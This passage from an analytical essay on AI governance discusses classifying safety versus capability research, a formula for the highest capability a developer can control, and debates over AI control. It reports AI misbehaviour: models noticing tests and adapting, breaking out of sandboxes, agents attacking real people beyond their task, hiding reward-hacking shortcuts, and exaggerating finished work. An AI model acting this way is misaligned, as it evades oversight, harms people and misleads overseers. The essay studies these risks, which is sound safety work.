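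Counting a doubtful safety project as capability research is less restrictive than it might seem, because a company could still do the project. But the project would have to compete with ordinary capability research for the limited compute, and the company might then drop it, even though the purpose of slowing down was to leave more time for such work.

Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that need little compute as negligible. This makes the rule easier to apply but weakens its coverage of safety research. A company could stay within a small exempt compute budget and still develop a method as valuable as the one behind InstructGPT, which also took little compute. It would still have to count the compute when it used the method to train its main models, so the rule could slow the use of such discoveries even if it did little to prevent them.

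### How a company could relabel its work

One of Dean and Larsen's main worries is that capability research will be misclassified as safety research. They point out that this can happen without anyone lying, because managers who can honestly describe a project in two ways will tend to choose the description that leaves more compute for training. Ren and colleagues had noticed something similar before any rule tied compute to how research was classified. People often accepted research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher had done it, though it would have passed for ordinary capability research with different authors and a new framing.

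A company could also split a project between its safety and capability teams. The safety team might run compute-heavy experiments on why models fail at long tasks, and the capability team might read the report and fix the failures. The log would correctly list the experiments under the safety team, and reading the report would take no compute. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the experiments should count as capability research because of their effect, but a classifier applied to the code and data might not detect that effect.

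Some evasions are easier to trace. If an agent assigned to safety work starts a training run, the log links the run to that agent. A company might instead disguise the work as ordinary sales by having a customer generate training data with the company's models, then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data.

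The published sample would catch large-scale relabelling more easily than small amounts. If disguised capability projects used 10% of the exempt compute, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. At 2%, the chance would be about 45%. Somebody would then have to recognise the project from the company's own description.

### Four example projects

Applying Dean and Larsen's definition to particular projects shows which cases are easy and which depend on later use.

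A misuse classifier, which blocks dangerous requests from users, is the easiest case. Dean and Larsen put the compute that runs such classifiers in its own category, outside capability research. Developing one would normally count as non-capability research. But if a company used the same classifier to choose better training data for its next model, that would be data filtering and would count as capability research.

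A better reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training, would usually count as capability research. The safety team may want it to penalise dishonest answers more reliably, but it will probably also help the language model give more useful ones. Ren and colleagues' results for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena support this, since people's preferences depend heavily on how capable the model is. A reward model that only recognised attempts to sabotage research would have a better case for exemption if training with it left general performance unchanged.

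An interpretability tool that looks for signs of deception inside a model would be exempt while researchers used it for that, but it would count as capability research if engineers used it to find out why a new design was learning slowly. The log might not help much with a delayed spillover. A reasonable auditor would have classified Anthropic's study of induction heads as safety research, and Anthropic's log would never have shown the later work on H3.

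Building an automated research assistant, an AI agent that plans and runs experiments, should be classified separately from using it. Training the agent to be a better researcher is capability research even if the safety team intends to be its only user, because the skills transfer easily. Using the finished agent could be exempt when the purpose is to test safeguards, but not when it is to improve training algorithms. Dean and Larsen's records of which jobs an agent starts are most useful for distinguishing these uses.

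### Intent, method, effect and use

A rule could instead classify these projects by purpose, by measured effect or by who may use the results. The table compares the likely outcomes, and the last column shows what happens if the results are published.

| Project | Intent | Method | Measured effect | Who may use the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Safety | Safety, unless it selects training data | Probably little capability gain | Exempt if published, but publication may help people evade it |
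| Better reward model | Often both | Capability | Often a gain in usefulness | Exempt if published, and rivals can use it too |
| Interpretability tool | Safety | Usually safety | Small at first, possibly large later | Exempt if published |
| Automated research assistant | Depends on the team | Capability to build; use depends on the task | Probably a large capability gain | Exempt if published, which a company would be reluctant to do |

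Intent is the easiest test to write into a company's own policy. It can help a team that sincerely wants to avoid speeding up AI choose its projects. But it is nearly useless to an outside regulator, who can't see motives. Good motives also don't prevent spillovers, as RLHF showed.

Auditors can check methods more easily because code, data and training runs leave records. But people have to guess which methods advance capabilities, and Ren and colleagues found that such guesses were often wrong. IFP, a think tank in Washington, proposes a narrower list of automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. Once these activities pass a threshold, it proposes encouraging companies to move resources from them into safety work or wider use of existing AI. Work not on the list would be unaffected, whereas Westover and Sheffield would count doubtful work by default. A short list disrupts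 less research but gives companies more room to relabel their work.

Measuring a project's effect on capabilities comes closest to testing what the rule is meant to limit. But the measurement comes after the company has used the compute, and a benchmark may miss gains in usefulness or discoveries that improve models a year later. Measurement would work best as a check on classifying projects by method. If an exempt project raised general benchmark scores, auditors could reclassify it and treat similar projects more strictly.

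### Publishing exempt research

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably separate safety research from capability research, because companies know far more about their own work and most projects probably involve both. Its main proposal in *How to pace the US frontier* would instead require each company to use a minimum share of its compute for safety research and publish the code and results. A company that used this compute for capability research would supply all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. Outsiders could also spot flagrant abuse.

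AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of perhaps 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies used all of it for capabilities. If the published work turned out to be mostly useful for safety, the minimum could rise to about 25%. With advance approval, companies could withhold some code, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. Researchers could ask independent auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors would have instructions to make sure any capability progress was published.

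Requiring too much openness could make the research less useful. A safety team might avoid its company's newest algorithms so as not to reveal them, and then learn less about the models that matter most.

A more basic objection is that publication spreads spillovers. Publishing capability research removes a company's private advantage but leaves the research available to everyone. Suppose three companies of equal size each do safety research with spillovers worth 5% of one company's compute. Each would gain 5% if they all kept their research private, but 15% if they published everything and none of the work overlapped. Real research overlaps a good deal, so the increase would be smaller, but the companies would still advance faster than the rule's designers might expect from looking at each separately.

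Publication would also benefit companies outside the rule. The AI Futures Project argues for slowing American companies partly because Chinese companies would then have worse algorithms to steal, and publication would give away some of that advantage. Lifland similarly worries that if companies delay training runs while continuing research, improvements they have not yet used could leak or be stolen.

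Publication also spreads safety methods, including to developers that would never have funded the research. For a test that detects sabotage, this benefit probably outweighs a small capability spillover. Publishing a much better reward model is harder to justify, and following the instruction to publish any capability progress would release the findings that a slowdown is supposed to hold back.

The AI Futures Project considers an alternative in which companies keep exempt research private. Auditors would check that the research was really about safety, estimate how much the company could gain by using the findings in its frontier models, and adjust the required share of safety compute accordingly. This would limit how far spillovers spread, but auditors would again have to make the judgements that publication was meant to avoid.

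## The highest capability level a developer can control

A company that slows its capability research still has to decide how capable it can let its systems become. Control weakens as the strongest systems surpass the people and weaker AI systems that oversee them. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* adds that precautions that still work may be too burdensome to use, and that eventually the company can't test them reliably. The UK AI Security Institute likewise argues that existing approaches won't be enough for systems whose ability to scheme (work secretly against their developers) is vastly above human level.

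Nobody knows exactly at what capability level control fails, so a careful developer has to stop scaling some distance below its best guess. A simple formula relates that distance to the developer's uncertainty.

### A formula for the limit

Suppose control fails at a capability level T. The company doesn't know T, but it describes its beliefs about T with a normal distribution (a bell curve) that has mean m and standard deviation s. It therefore thinks there is about a 68% chance that T lies within s of m. A system at level c is too capable to control if T is lower than c. The chance of this is

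P(T < c) = Φ((c − m) / s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the company accepts a chance of failure e, its highest controllable level L is the value of c at which this probability equals e:

L = m − z(e) × s

Here z(e) is how many standard deviations the company must stay below its best guess. It is 1.28 if e is 10%, 2.33 if e is 1% and 3.09 if e is 0.1%.

Capability can be measured in doublings of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, with today's best model at level 0. Suppose m is 10 and s is 2. The company's best guess is then that control will fail when effective compute has grown about 1,000-fold. If it accepts a 1% chance of failure, its limit is 10 − 2.326 × 2, or about 5.35 doublings, so it would have to stop at about 41 times today's effective compute.

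These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured m or s in this way. Even much more detailed calculations can't give a reliable forecast yet. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* describes a quantitative model of whether people will keep control of advanced AI, and says that several parameters are too uncertain for the model to predict which future is likely. The model is meant to show which uncertainties matter most, and the formula here is useful for the same purpose.

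The chance of failure, e, is the chance that the safeguards would not stop a system that tried to defeat them. The chance of a catastrophe is lower if the system might not try. If the company thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has bad aims, and this is unrelated to whether the safeguards work, a 1% chance of failure means a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. But a company that accepts a higher e for this reason is relying partly on alignment.

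### Better safeguards and better measurement

The company can raise its limit by increasing m with better control techniques, which make the safeguards work on more capable systems, or by reducing s with better measurement. In the example, halving s raises the limit to 7.67, or about 204 times today's effective compute. To get the same result from better safeguards alone, the company would have to increase m by 2.33, so that the safeguards worked on systems with five times as much effective compute.

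| Situation | m | s | Forecast error f | Highest controllable level | Effective compute relative to today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5.35 | 41 times |
| Better measurement | 10 | 1 | 0 | 7.67 | 204 times |
| Better but poorly tested safeguards | 12 | 3 | 0 | 5.02 | 32 times |
| Starting point with forecast error | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4.80 | 28 times |
| Better measurement with forecast error | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6.71 | 105 times |

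The more cautious a company is, the more it gains from measurement. If the company accepted a 10% chance of failure, halving s would raise its limit by only 1.28 doublings. If it accepted a 50% chance, it would set its limit at its best guess, and narrowing the uncertainty around that guess would not change the limit on average.

A new safeguard can change both quantities. Suppose it raises the company's best guess from 10 to 12, but the company understands it so poorly that s rises from 2 to 3. The limit then falls to 5.02, even though the safeguard is probably an improvement. To go further than it could with the old safeguard, the company would first have to test the new one or keep the old one in place as well.

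When the company decides whether to train its next model, it also has to forecast how capable that model will be. Let f be the standard deviation of the forecast error. If this error is unrelated to the error in the company's estimate of T, √(s² + f²) replaces s in the formula. With s at 2 and f at 1, the combined standard deviation is 2.24 and the limit falls from 5.35 to 4.80. Forecast error matters more when the estimate of T is more precise. With s at 1, the same forecast error lowers the limit by 0.96 doublings instead of 0.55.

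A company can test a model after training and decide not to use it, but training a model that is too capable is already risky. Redwood Research points out that misalignment might appear temporarily during training even if the finished model is well aligned. It also worries that a company might irrationally decide to use a model it knows is scheming.

### How the formula can mislead

A normal distribution treats very large errors as extremely unlikely. Suppose the company's beliefs instead follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which gives extreme values more probability, with the same mean (10) and standard deviation (2). For a 1% chance of failure, the limit falls only from 5.35 to 4.76. For a 0.1% chance, it falls from 3.82 to −1.80, which is well below today's model. A company can't make itself much safer just by setting a very small e in its policy, because the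 limit then depends on the part of the distribution it has the least evidence about.

There is good reason to expect large errors. Companies can estimate risk with control evaluations, in which a team of people looks for ways an untrusted model could defeat the safeguards. If such an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood Research thinks the real figure would probably be more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation might be flawed. This range is a judgement rather than a measurement. For the chance of failure at level 5.35 to be that high, s would have to be between 2.8 and 5.5. A company that still insisted on a 1% chance would then have to stop at level 3.4 or lower, and at the upper end of Redwood's range, even today's model would be too risky to run.

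Repeating tests reduces only the errors that differ from test to test. Suppose each test estimates T with a standard deviation of 4. If the errors are independent, averaging 16 tests reduces the standard deviation, s, to 1, and the limit is 7.67. If the tests also share an error with a standard deviation of 1.5, s is 1.80 and the limit is 5.81. More tests of the same kind could not raise the limit above 6.51, however many the company ran.

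Shared errors also tend to make safeguards look better than they are. The people attacking the safeguards may be worse at it than the model would be, or the model may hide some of its abilities during the test. If the company's best guess for the highest level it can control is 10 but the evidence, correctly interpreted, supports 8, the chance of failure at level 5.35 is 9% instead of 1%. Testers usually know the direction of this bias but not its size, so they can't correct for it precisely.

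#### More than one kind of capability

Effective compute is an input, and two companies could use the same amount to produce systems with different strengths. Burden and Hernandez Orallo, in *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, object to linking risk to a single, poorly defined level of intelligence and prefer to treat generality, capability and control separately. *How to evaluate control measures for LLM agents?* also avoids a single score and bases its control levels mainly on the abilities relevant to particular threats.

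The formula can handle several threats. Suppose control can fail in five unrelated ways, each with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. To keep the total chance of failure at about 1%, the company has to keep the chance of each at about 0.2%, which lowers the limit to 4.24. If all five instead depend on the same ability, the limit stays at 5.35. The real limit is probably somewhere in between, since a system that is better at planning is likely to be better at most ways of defeating safeguards.

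Unevenness can also help the company, because it could improve the abilities it needs while holding back some of the dangerous ones. Redwood Research recommends this, and would avoid making a system superhuman at anything that isn't much use for safety.

#### Measurement that brings bad news

Better measurement raises the limit on average, but it may lower it in a particular case. Suppose the company plans a study that will reduce s from 2 to 1. This cuts the variance from 4 to 1, a reduction of 3, so before the study the company should expect its new best guess to be normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of √3, or 1.73. The new limit will be 2.33 below the new best guess. It will be lower than the old limit if the new best guess is below 7.67, which has about a 9% chance of happening.

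If the new best guess is 6, for example, the limit falls to 3.67. A company that was already running a system at level 5.35 would learn that the chance of failure was about 26%, not 1%. It would have to strengthen its safeguards quickly or go back to a weaker system. The danger would have existed without the study, so the possibility of bad news is not a good reason to skip the study. But it does give the company a motive to do so, especially if customers or its own researchers depend on the stronger system.

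### Whether the limit is high enough to be useful

A limit on capability would still leave people with very useful AI. Rodriguez and Cox, discussing the *AI 2040* scenario, argue that even AI frozen at today's capabilities would, over 20 years, change the world about as much as the internet did. But if a company hopes to eventually go beyond what it can control, its systems also have to be good enough at safety research to make that possible.

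*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises draft research notes that accompany the scenario. They are about a careful company with a lead of 1 to 12 months over its competitors. The notes define two thresholds:

- **Max-C** is the highest capability at which control remains effective. Above it, either the safeguards can't contain the system or they cost too much compared with the useful work it does.
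- **Min-H** is the lowest general capability at which a company could hand over the management of AI development to its AI systems, provided they were also aligned. They would have to be able to automate both AI research and technical safety work, perhaps after some narrow improvements.

Max-C corresponds to T in the formula, so a cautious company would stop well short of it. Whether Min-H is below the highest controllable level is crucial. If Min-H were at level 7 in the example, the company could reach it with s at 1 but not with s at 2, because the same safeguards would then limit it to level 5.35.

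Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who co-wrote the notes, favours handing over to AI systems only slightly above the minimum. Redwood Research argues that less capable systems are easier to oversee, less likely to be scheming, and less damaging if stolen or misused. It adds that the developer is more likely to be able to keep them under control before the handover, while it tests them and gets useful work from them.

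Redwood doesn't think the extra speed of a more capable system matters much. AI systems no cleverer than the best human experts might already run more than 30 times as fast as people. If people need several months to make the handover safe, those months take up most of the total time, so it makes little difference whether the systems then work 20 or 500 times as fast as people. The first systems could also spend a long time, by their own standards, deciding whether to build more capable ones.

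If this is right, the company only needs to control systems roughly as capable as top experts, not a superintelligence, for long enough to find out whether it can trust them. But the minimum capability required may be higher than it sounds. If safety research requires an AI system to learn from small amounts of information as well as the best human experts do, the same system could probably become far better than people at most things by training on much more data. Redwood tentatively thinks that safety research doesn't require this learning ability.

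The company might also lower the minimum by training its systems in the skills that safety research needs most, such as reasoning about confusing questions whose answers are hard to check. According to the notes, such training is itself capability research. It could let the company stop at a lower general capability level, but it could also speed up AI progress, particularly if the company published its methods.

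Systems below Min-H would be useful too. By the notes' estimate, AI will speed up safety research about 3-fold on average over a period in which its effect on the labour that goes into AI research grows from 3-fold to 15-fold. One version of the calculation raises the effect on labour to the power of 0.6, which gives a speed-up of 1.9-fold at the start and 5.1-fold at the end. On these estimates, a company that used AI equally for both kinds of research would widen the gap between capability and safety, so it would have to direct much of this AI labour to safety work.

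Greenblatt and his co-author recommend pausing at Min-H by default. They would consider stopping earlier if control didn't work up to that point, or if the company had a large lead. They would consider going further if the limits of weaker systems were slowing safety research and the company could control stronger ones. They doubt that these limits will slow the research, because people would still have to understand it before relying on it, and stronger systems wouldn't speed that up.

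They also think a company in this position should probably accept some risk of losing control before Min-H, so that it has more time to prepare the handover. This conflicts with a strict limit on the chance of failure, but they assume a rival will overtake the company within a year. They don't consider the plan safe, and call a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

The trade-off changes with more time. Redwood Research thinks that a company with only a little time to spare should spend relatively more of it near the highest capability level it can make somewhat safe, possibly the highest controllable level. With about ten years, Redwood would have the company slow down throughout and also wait at the highest level before handing over. With decades, Redwood would have it either slow the whole process or pause immediately. The case for rising slowly from the start is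 therefore strongest when the company, or everyone together, can delay for years.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that controlling early systems would leave most of the danger in place. In his simplified picture, the first AI to transform research is roughly as capable as people, and superintelligence comes later. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower people unless somebody first solves some hard alignment problems. He thinks early systems are unlikely to cause such a catastrophe themselves, and that they matter mainly because developers hope to use them to solve those problems.

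Wentworth thinks the most likely way for this to fail is through "slop", work that looks fine at first but is wrong. A company asks its AI for a way to align superintelligence and gets a convincing proposal that nobody can test properly without building a superintelligence. The researchers believe it, go ahead, and discover the mistake too late. They might ask the AI to look for flaws in its own proposal, but finding an argument that persuades them is easier than solving the problem.

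None of this requires the AI to scheme, but Wentworth says control research is almost entirely about scheming. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the chance that early AI schemes successfully, but thinks most of the risk comes from elsewhere. Adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't solve the problem, because each generation would have to help align the next. Applied to the formula, his objection is that keeping e low protects a company from its AI's attacks but not from the AI's bad advice.

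Some evidence supports Wentworth's concern. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from Redwood Research, the organisation most associated with control, reports that AI systems often exaggerate what they have done, play down problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't. This happens mostly on larger and harder tasks. The post is based on personal experience of using the systems and doesn't show how bad their alignment research would be. But a company that can't rely on an AI's account of an ordinary project should be wary of its account of how to align a superintelligence.

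#### Replies from supporters of control

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but he didn't think they showed that control should receive less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He considers it plainly valuable to stop early systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a massive scale. He counts getting useful research from a scheming AI as part of control, though he admitted that most past work had focused on preventing catastrophes. He also expects control to reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" systems.

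Eight months later, Wentworth answered that he and Shlegeris had found their main disagreement but had not debated it. Wentworth expects scheming by early systems to be unlikely or fairly easy to fix compared with other problems, while Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Another commenter illustrated the argument with a hypothetical example. In it, early AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and, if it doesn't, later AI has a 99% chance of causing one. Spending a billion dollars on control reduces the early risk to 5%, while spending it on alignment instead reduces the later risk to 98%.

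| Spending | Chance of surviving early AI | Chance of then surviving later AI | Overall chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| Control | 95% | 1% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 90% | 2% | 1.80% |

The commenter concluded that both were well worth the money. That is reasonable, but on these numbers a billion dollars spent on alignment does 18 times as much good, which supports Wentworth's view of priorities. The calculation also assumes that control doesn't affect the later risk. If control lets people get honest alignment research from systems that would otherwise sabotage it, the later risk should fall too.

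One defender of control argued that early AI does not have to solve the alignment of superintelligence. People could aim for trustworthy systems that are better than humans at safety research but not superintelligent, then leave later problems to them. This plan, which is the same as handing over near Min-H, leaves people a much smaller task, but they would still have to judge whether the systems' work was good before they stopped checking it. Wentworth's objection therefore applies to the handover too, and better control would not be enough to answer it.

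A critic of control who supported Wentworth objected that better oversight could speed up work on superintelligence as much as work on alignment, so that alignment never catches up. The critic would have thought better of the strategy if it had explicitly included some kind of pause. Shlegeris answered that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Slow scaling would supply the missing part, provided the company kept its controlled systems away from capability research.

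## Why the limit is uncertain and what narrows the uncertainty

The formula for the highest controllable level sums up a developer's uncertainty in one number, but the developer can misjudge how capable a model is, how it will behave outside tests, or how well the safeguards around it will hold. These mistakes are hard to tell apart. For example, if a new model misbehaves less often in tests than the last one did, it may have better aims, or it may just be better at noticing tests.

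### How capable a model is

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do is METR's "time horizon". METR estimates how long a skilled professional needs for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve has the form

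P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also doesn't make every two-hour task a coin toss. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

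In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had reached horizons of about 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

METR needed new, harder tasks to measure this. In May it had warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described the problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the pace METR reported in November, models would take about 13 months to go from the bottom of that interval to the top.

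Longer tasks solve this only until models can do them too, and they are expensive to create. Having two people each attempt 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. For the longest tasks, METR therefore relies more often on guesses about how long people take. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the true value of a horizon measured at 27 hours could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. A developer can therefore know fairly well how fast it is approaching its limit without knowing how far away the limit is.

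Hours of human work are also an uneven scale for AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures AI capability in equal steps, the way degrees Celsius measure temperature. If so, a safety margin of a given size may mean different things at different points on the scale.

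The measured tasks also leave out much. Models did much worse on the tasks in METR's new collection that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

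Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read 27 hours as a measure of ordinary work, and METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most jobs. The comparison is less reassuring about control, because a model could be a poor research manager and still be dangerous. Hacking resembles METR's tasks more than office work does, since an agent gets clear feedback on whether it has broken into a computer system.

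### How fast capability is rising

How well a developer can forecast its next model's capability depends on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outsiders can barely see this speedup. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

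The figures below come from Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report in August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from an indicator in the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main analysis of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
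| METR's overall judgement in November | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 times also plausible |

The uncertainty matters because a developer that underestimates the pace of progress could pass its limit in a single step. Suppose a new model would have been two doublings of effective compute ahead of the last one at the old pace. It would be 2.6 doublings ahead if progress were 1.3 times as fast and 6 doublings ahead if progress were 3 times as fast.

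METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up by October, though Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share. The pace might level off if the main cause were hiring, but each new model could raise it again if the main cause is AI. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so the doubling may not extend to everything a model does.

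METR criticised Anthropic's August report for understating how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That threshold is a doubling of the earlier pace, if AI is plausibly the cause, and the measurements are too imprecise to show which side of two the company was on.

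METR (2026) had already complained, in its review of Anthropic's February report, that the company did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to provide much evidence.

Outsiders can't fully check METR's verdict either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Publishing how a developer measured the pace of its research can be a capability spillover.

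### How the model behaves outside tests

On one measure, Anthropic's models became much better behaved in 2026. The company tests them in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, which it deliberately weakens so that a model can get around the barriers. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives rates of 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2.

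The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Researchers call this ability to notice tests "evaluation awareness".

The two results come from different tests, and a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it, so the fall from 39% to 3.1% could be mostly real. But evaluation awareness greatly reduces how much a developer can learn from good behaviour. If a model commits no violations in 1,000 test runs, the developer can normally be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 96% of those runs, only 40 are free of suspicion, and they rule out only rates above about 7%. Those 40 may also be unusual in other ways,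 and the model may have had suspicions that it did not write down.

Other evidence suggests the problem is general. METR's *Notes* include a November 2026 study in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor used AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). More realistic tests would help, but testers would have to keep improving them as models got better at detecting them.

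Evaluation awareness doesn't explain all behaviour in tests. AISI disclosed in August that agents in one of its cybersecurity tests had acted against real people, well beyond their task. When AISI replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. The model may have treated this information as false, or it may not have treated harm to a real person as a reason to stop. Newer Claude models attacked less in the replay, but their transcripts also more often included statements that they were in a test, so the improvement is as hard to interpret as the one in Anthropic's sandbox.

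#### How training can damage the evidence

Researchers can often see that a model suspects a test because current models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is useful only while it reflects what the model is doing, and training can easily change that. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a case in which Google wanted to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, ways of getting a good score without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

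Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have seen a large improvement. They would have needed to know exactly which parts of the model's output the penalty applied to in order to interpret the count correctly. Google doesn't intentionally penalise models' reasoning, and gave the accident as an example of why. A company that made the same mistake without noticing would become more confident for the wrong reason.

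### How well the safeguards hold

Anthropic's chief executive describes the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, and the safeguards around them did not prevent it. A failure like this is much stronger evidence than a year without visible trouble, because it shows that those safeguards were not enough for agents that capable.

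It can still be hard to tell which safeguards a failure is evidence against. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker, and had switched off the model's usual protections against misuse in cyberattacks. The incident was therefore evidence about how AISI ran its tests, and much weaker evidence about how well a company's full set of safeguards would work.

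One way to narrow the uncertainty is to break a safeguard down into the claims it depends on. METR did this in September for a monitor that reviews each action of an AI agent and blocks harmful ones. It listed what would have to be true for the monitor to work, the evidence for each claim and the remaining gaps. This exercise can lower confidence in a safeguard. If a safeguard depends on five independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 77%.

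Some safeguards also get weaker as models change. Developers commonly use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties of models that make this possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The capability level at which control fails can therefore drop while the developer is still trying to measure it, and evidence that a monitor worked on last year's model may no longer apply.

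### Whether to wait or to build stronger models

If a developer could reduce these uncertainties only by building stronger models, slowing down would achieve little. Amodei thinks this was the situation in 2023, when some people first called for a pause. Models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone significantly, so researchers could not have learned much about those dangers from them. He argues that current models are a "gold mine" for such research and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the risk. The many examples of misbehaviour in 2026 support the first claim. How much an extra year or two would help is less certain and differs between methods.

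#### Forecasts checked against results

A developer can find out how large its forecast errors are likely to be if forecasters write down what they expect and compare it with what happens. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. By March, Cotra thought this was much too low, but METR's November figure was close to it at 27 hours, though the comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year, so there was no sign of the slowdown yet.

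Forecasters did worse on how much AI would speed up research. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

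An event given a 4% chance can happen through bad luck, but when several well-informed people are wrong in the same direction, they probably share a mistaken assumption. METR's estimate is also uncertain. If the true pace is near the bottom of its range, Greenblatt's forecast was about right.

Waiting does little to improve a developer's forecasts about its next model, because it can test them only by building that model. It can practise other predictions without a new model. For example, before a team tries to break a safeguard, the developer could write down how often it expects the team to succeed. A record of such predictions would show whether the developer's confidence in its safeguards was justified, and the developer could build up that record without increasing capability.

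#### Evaluators inside the company

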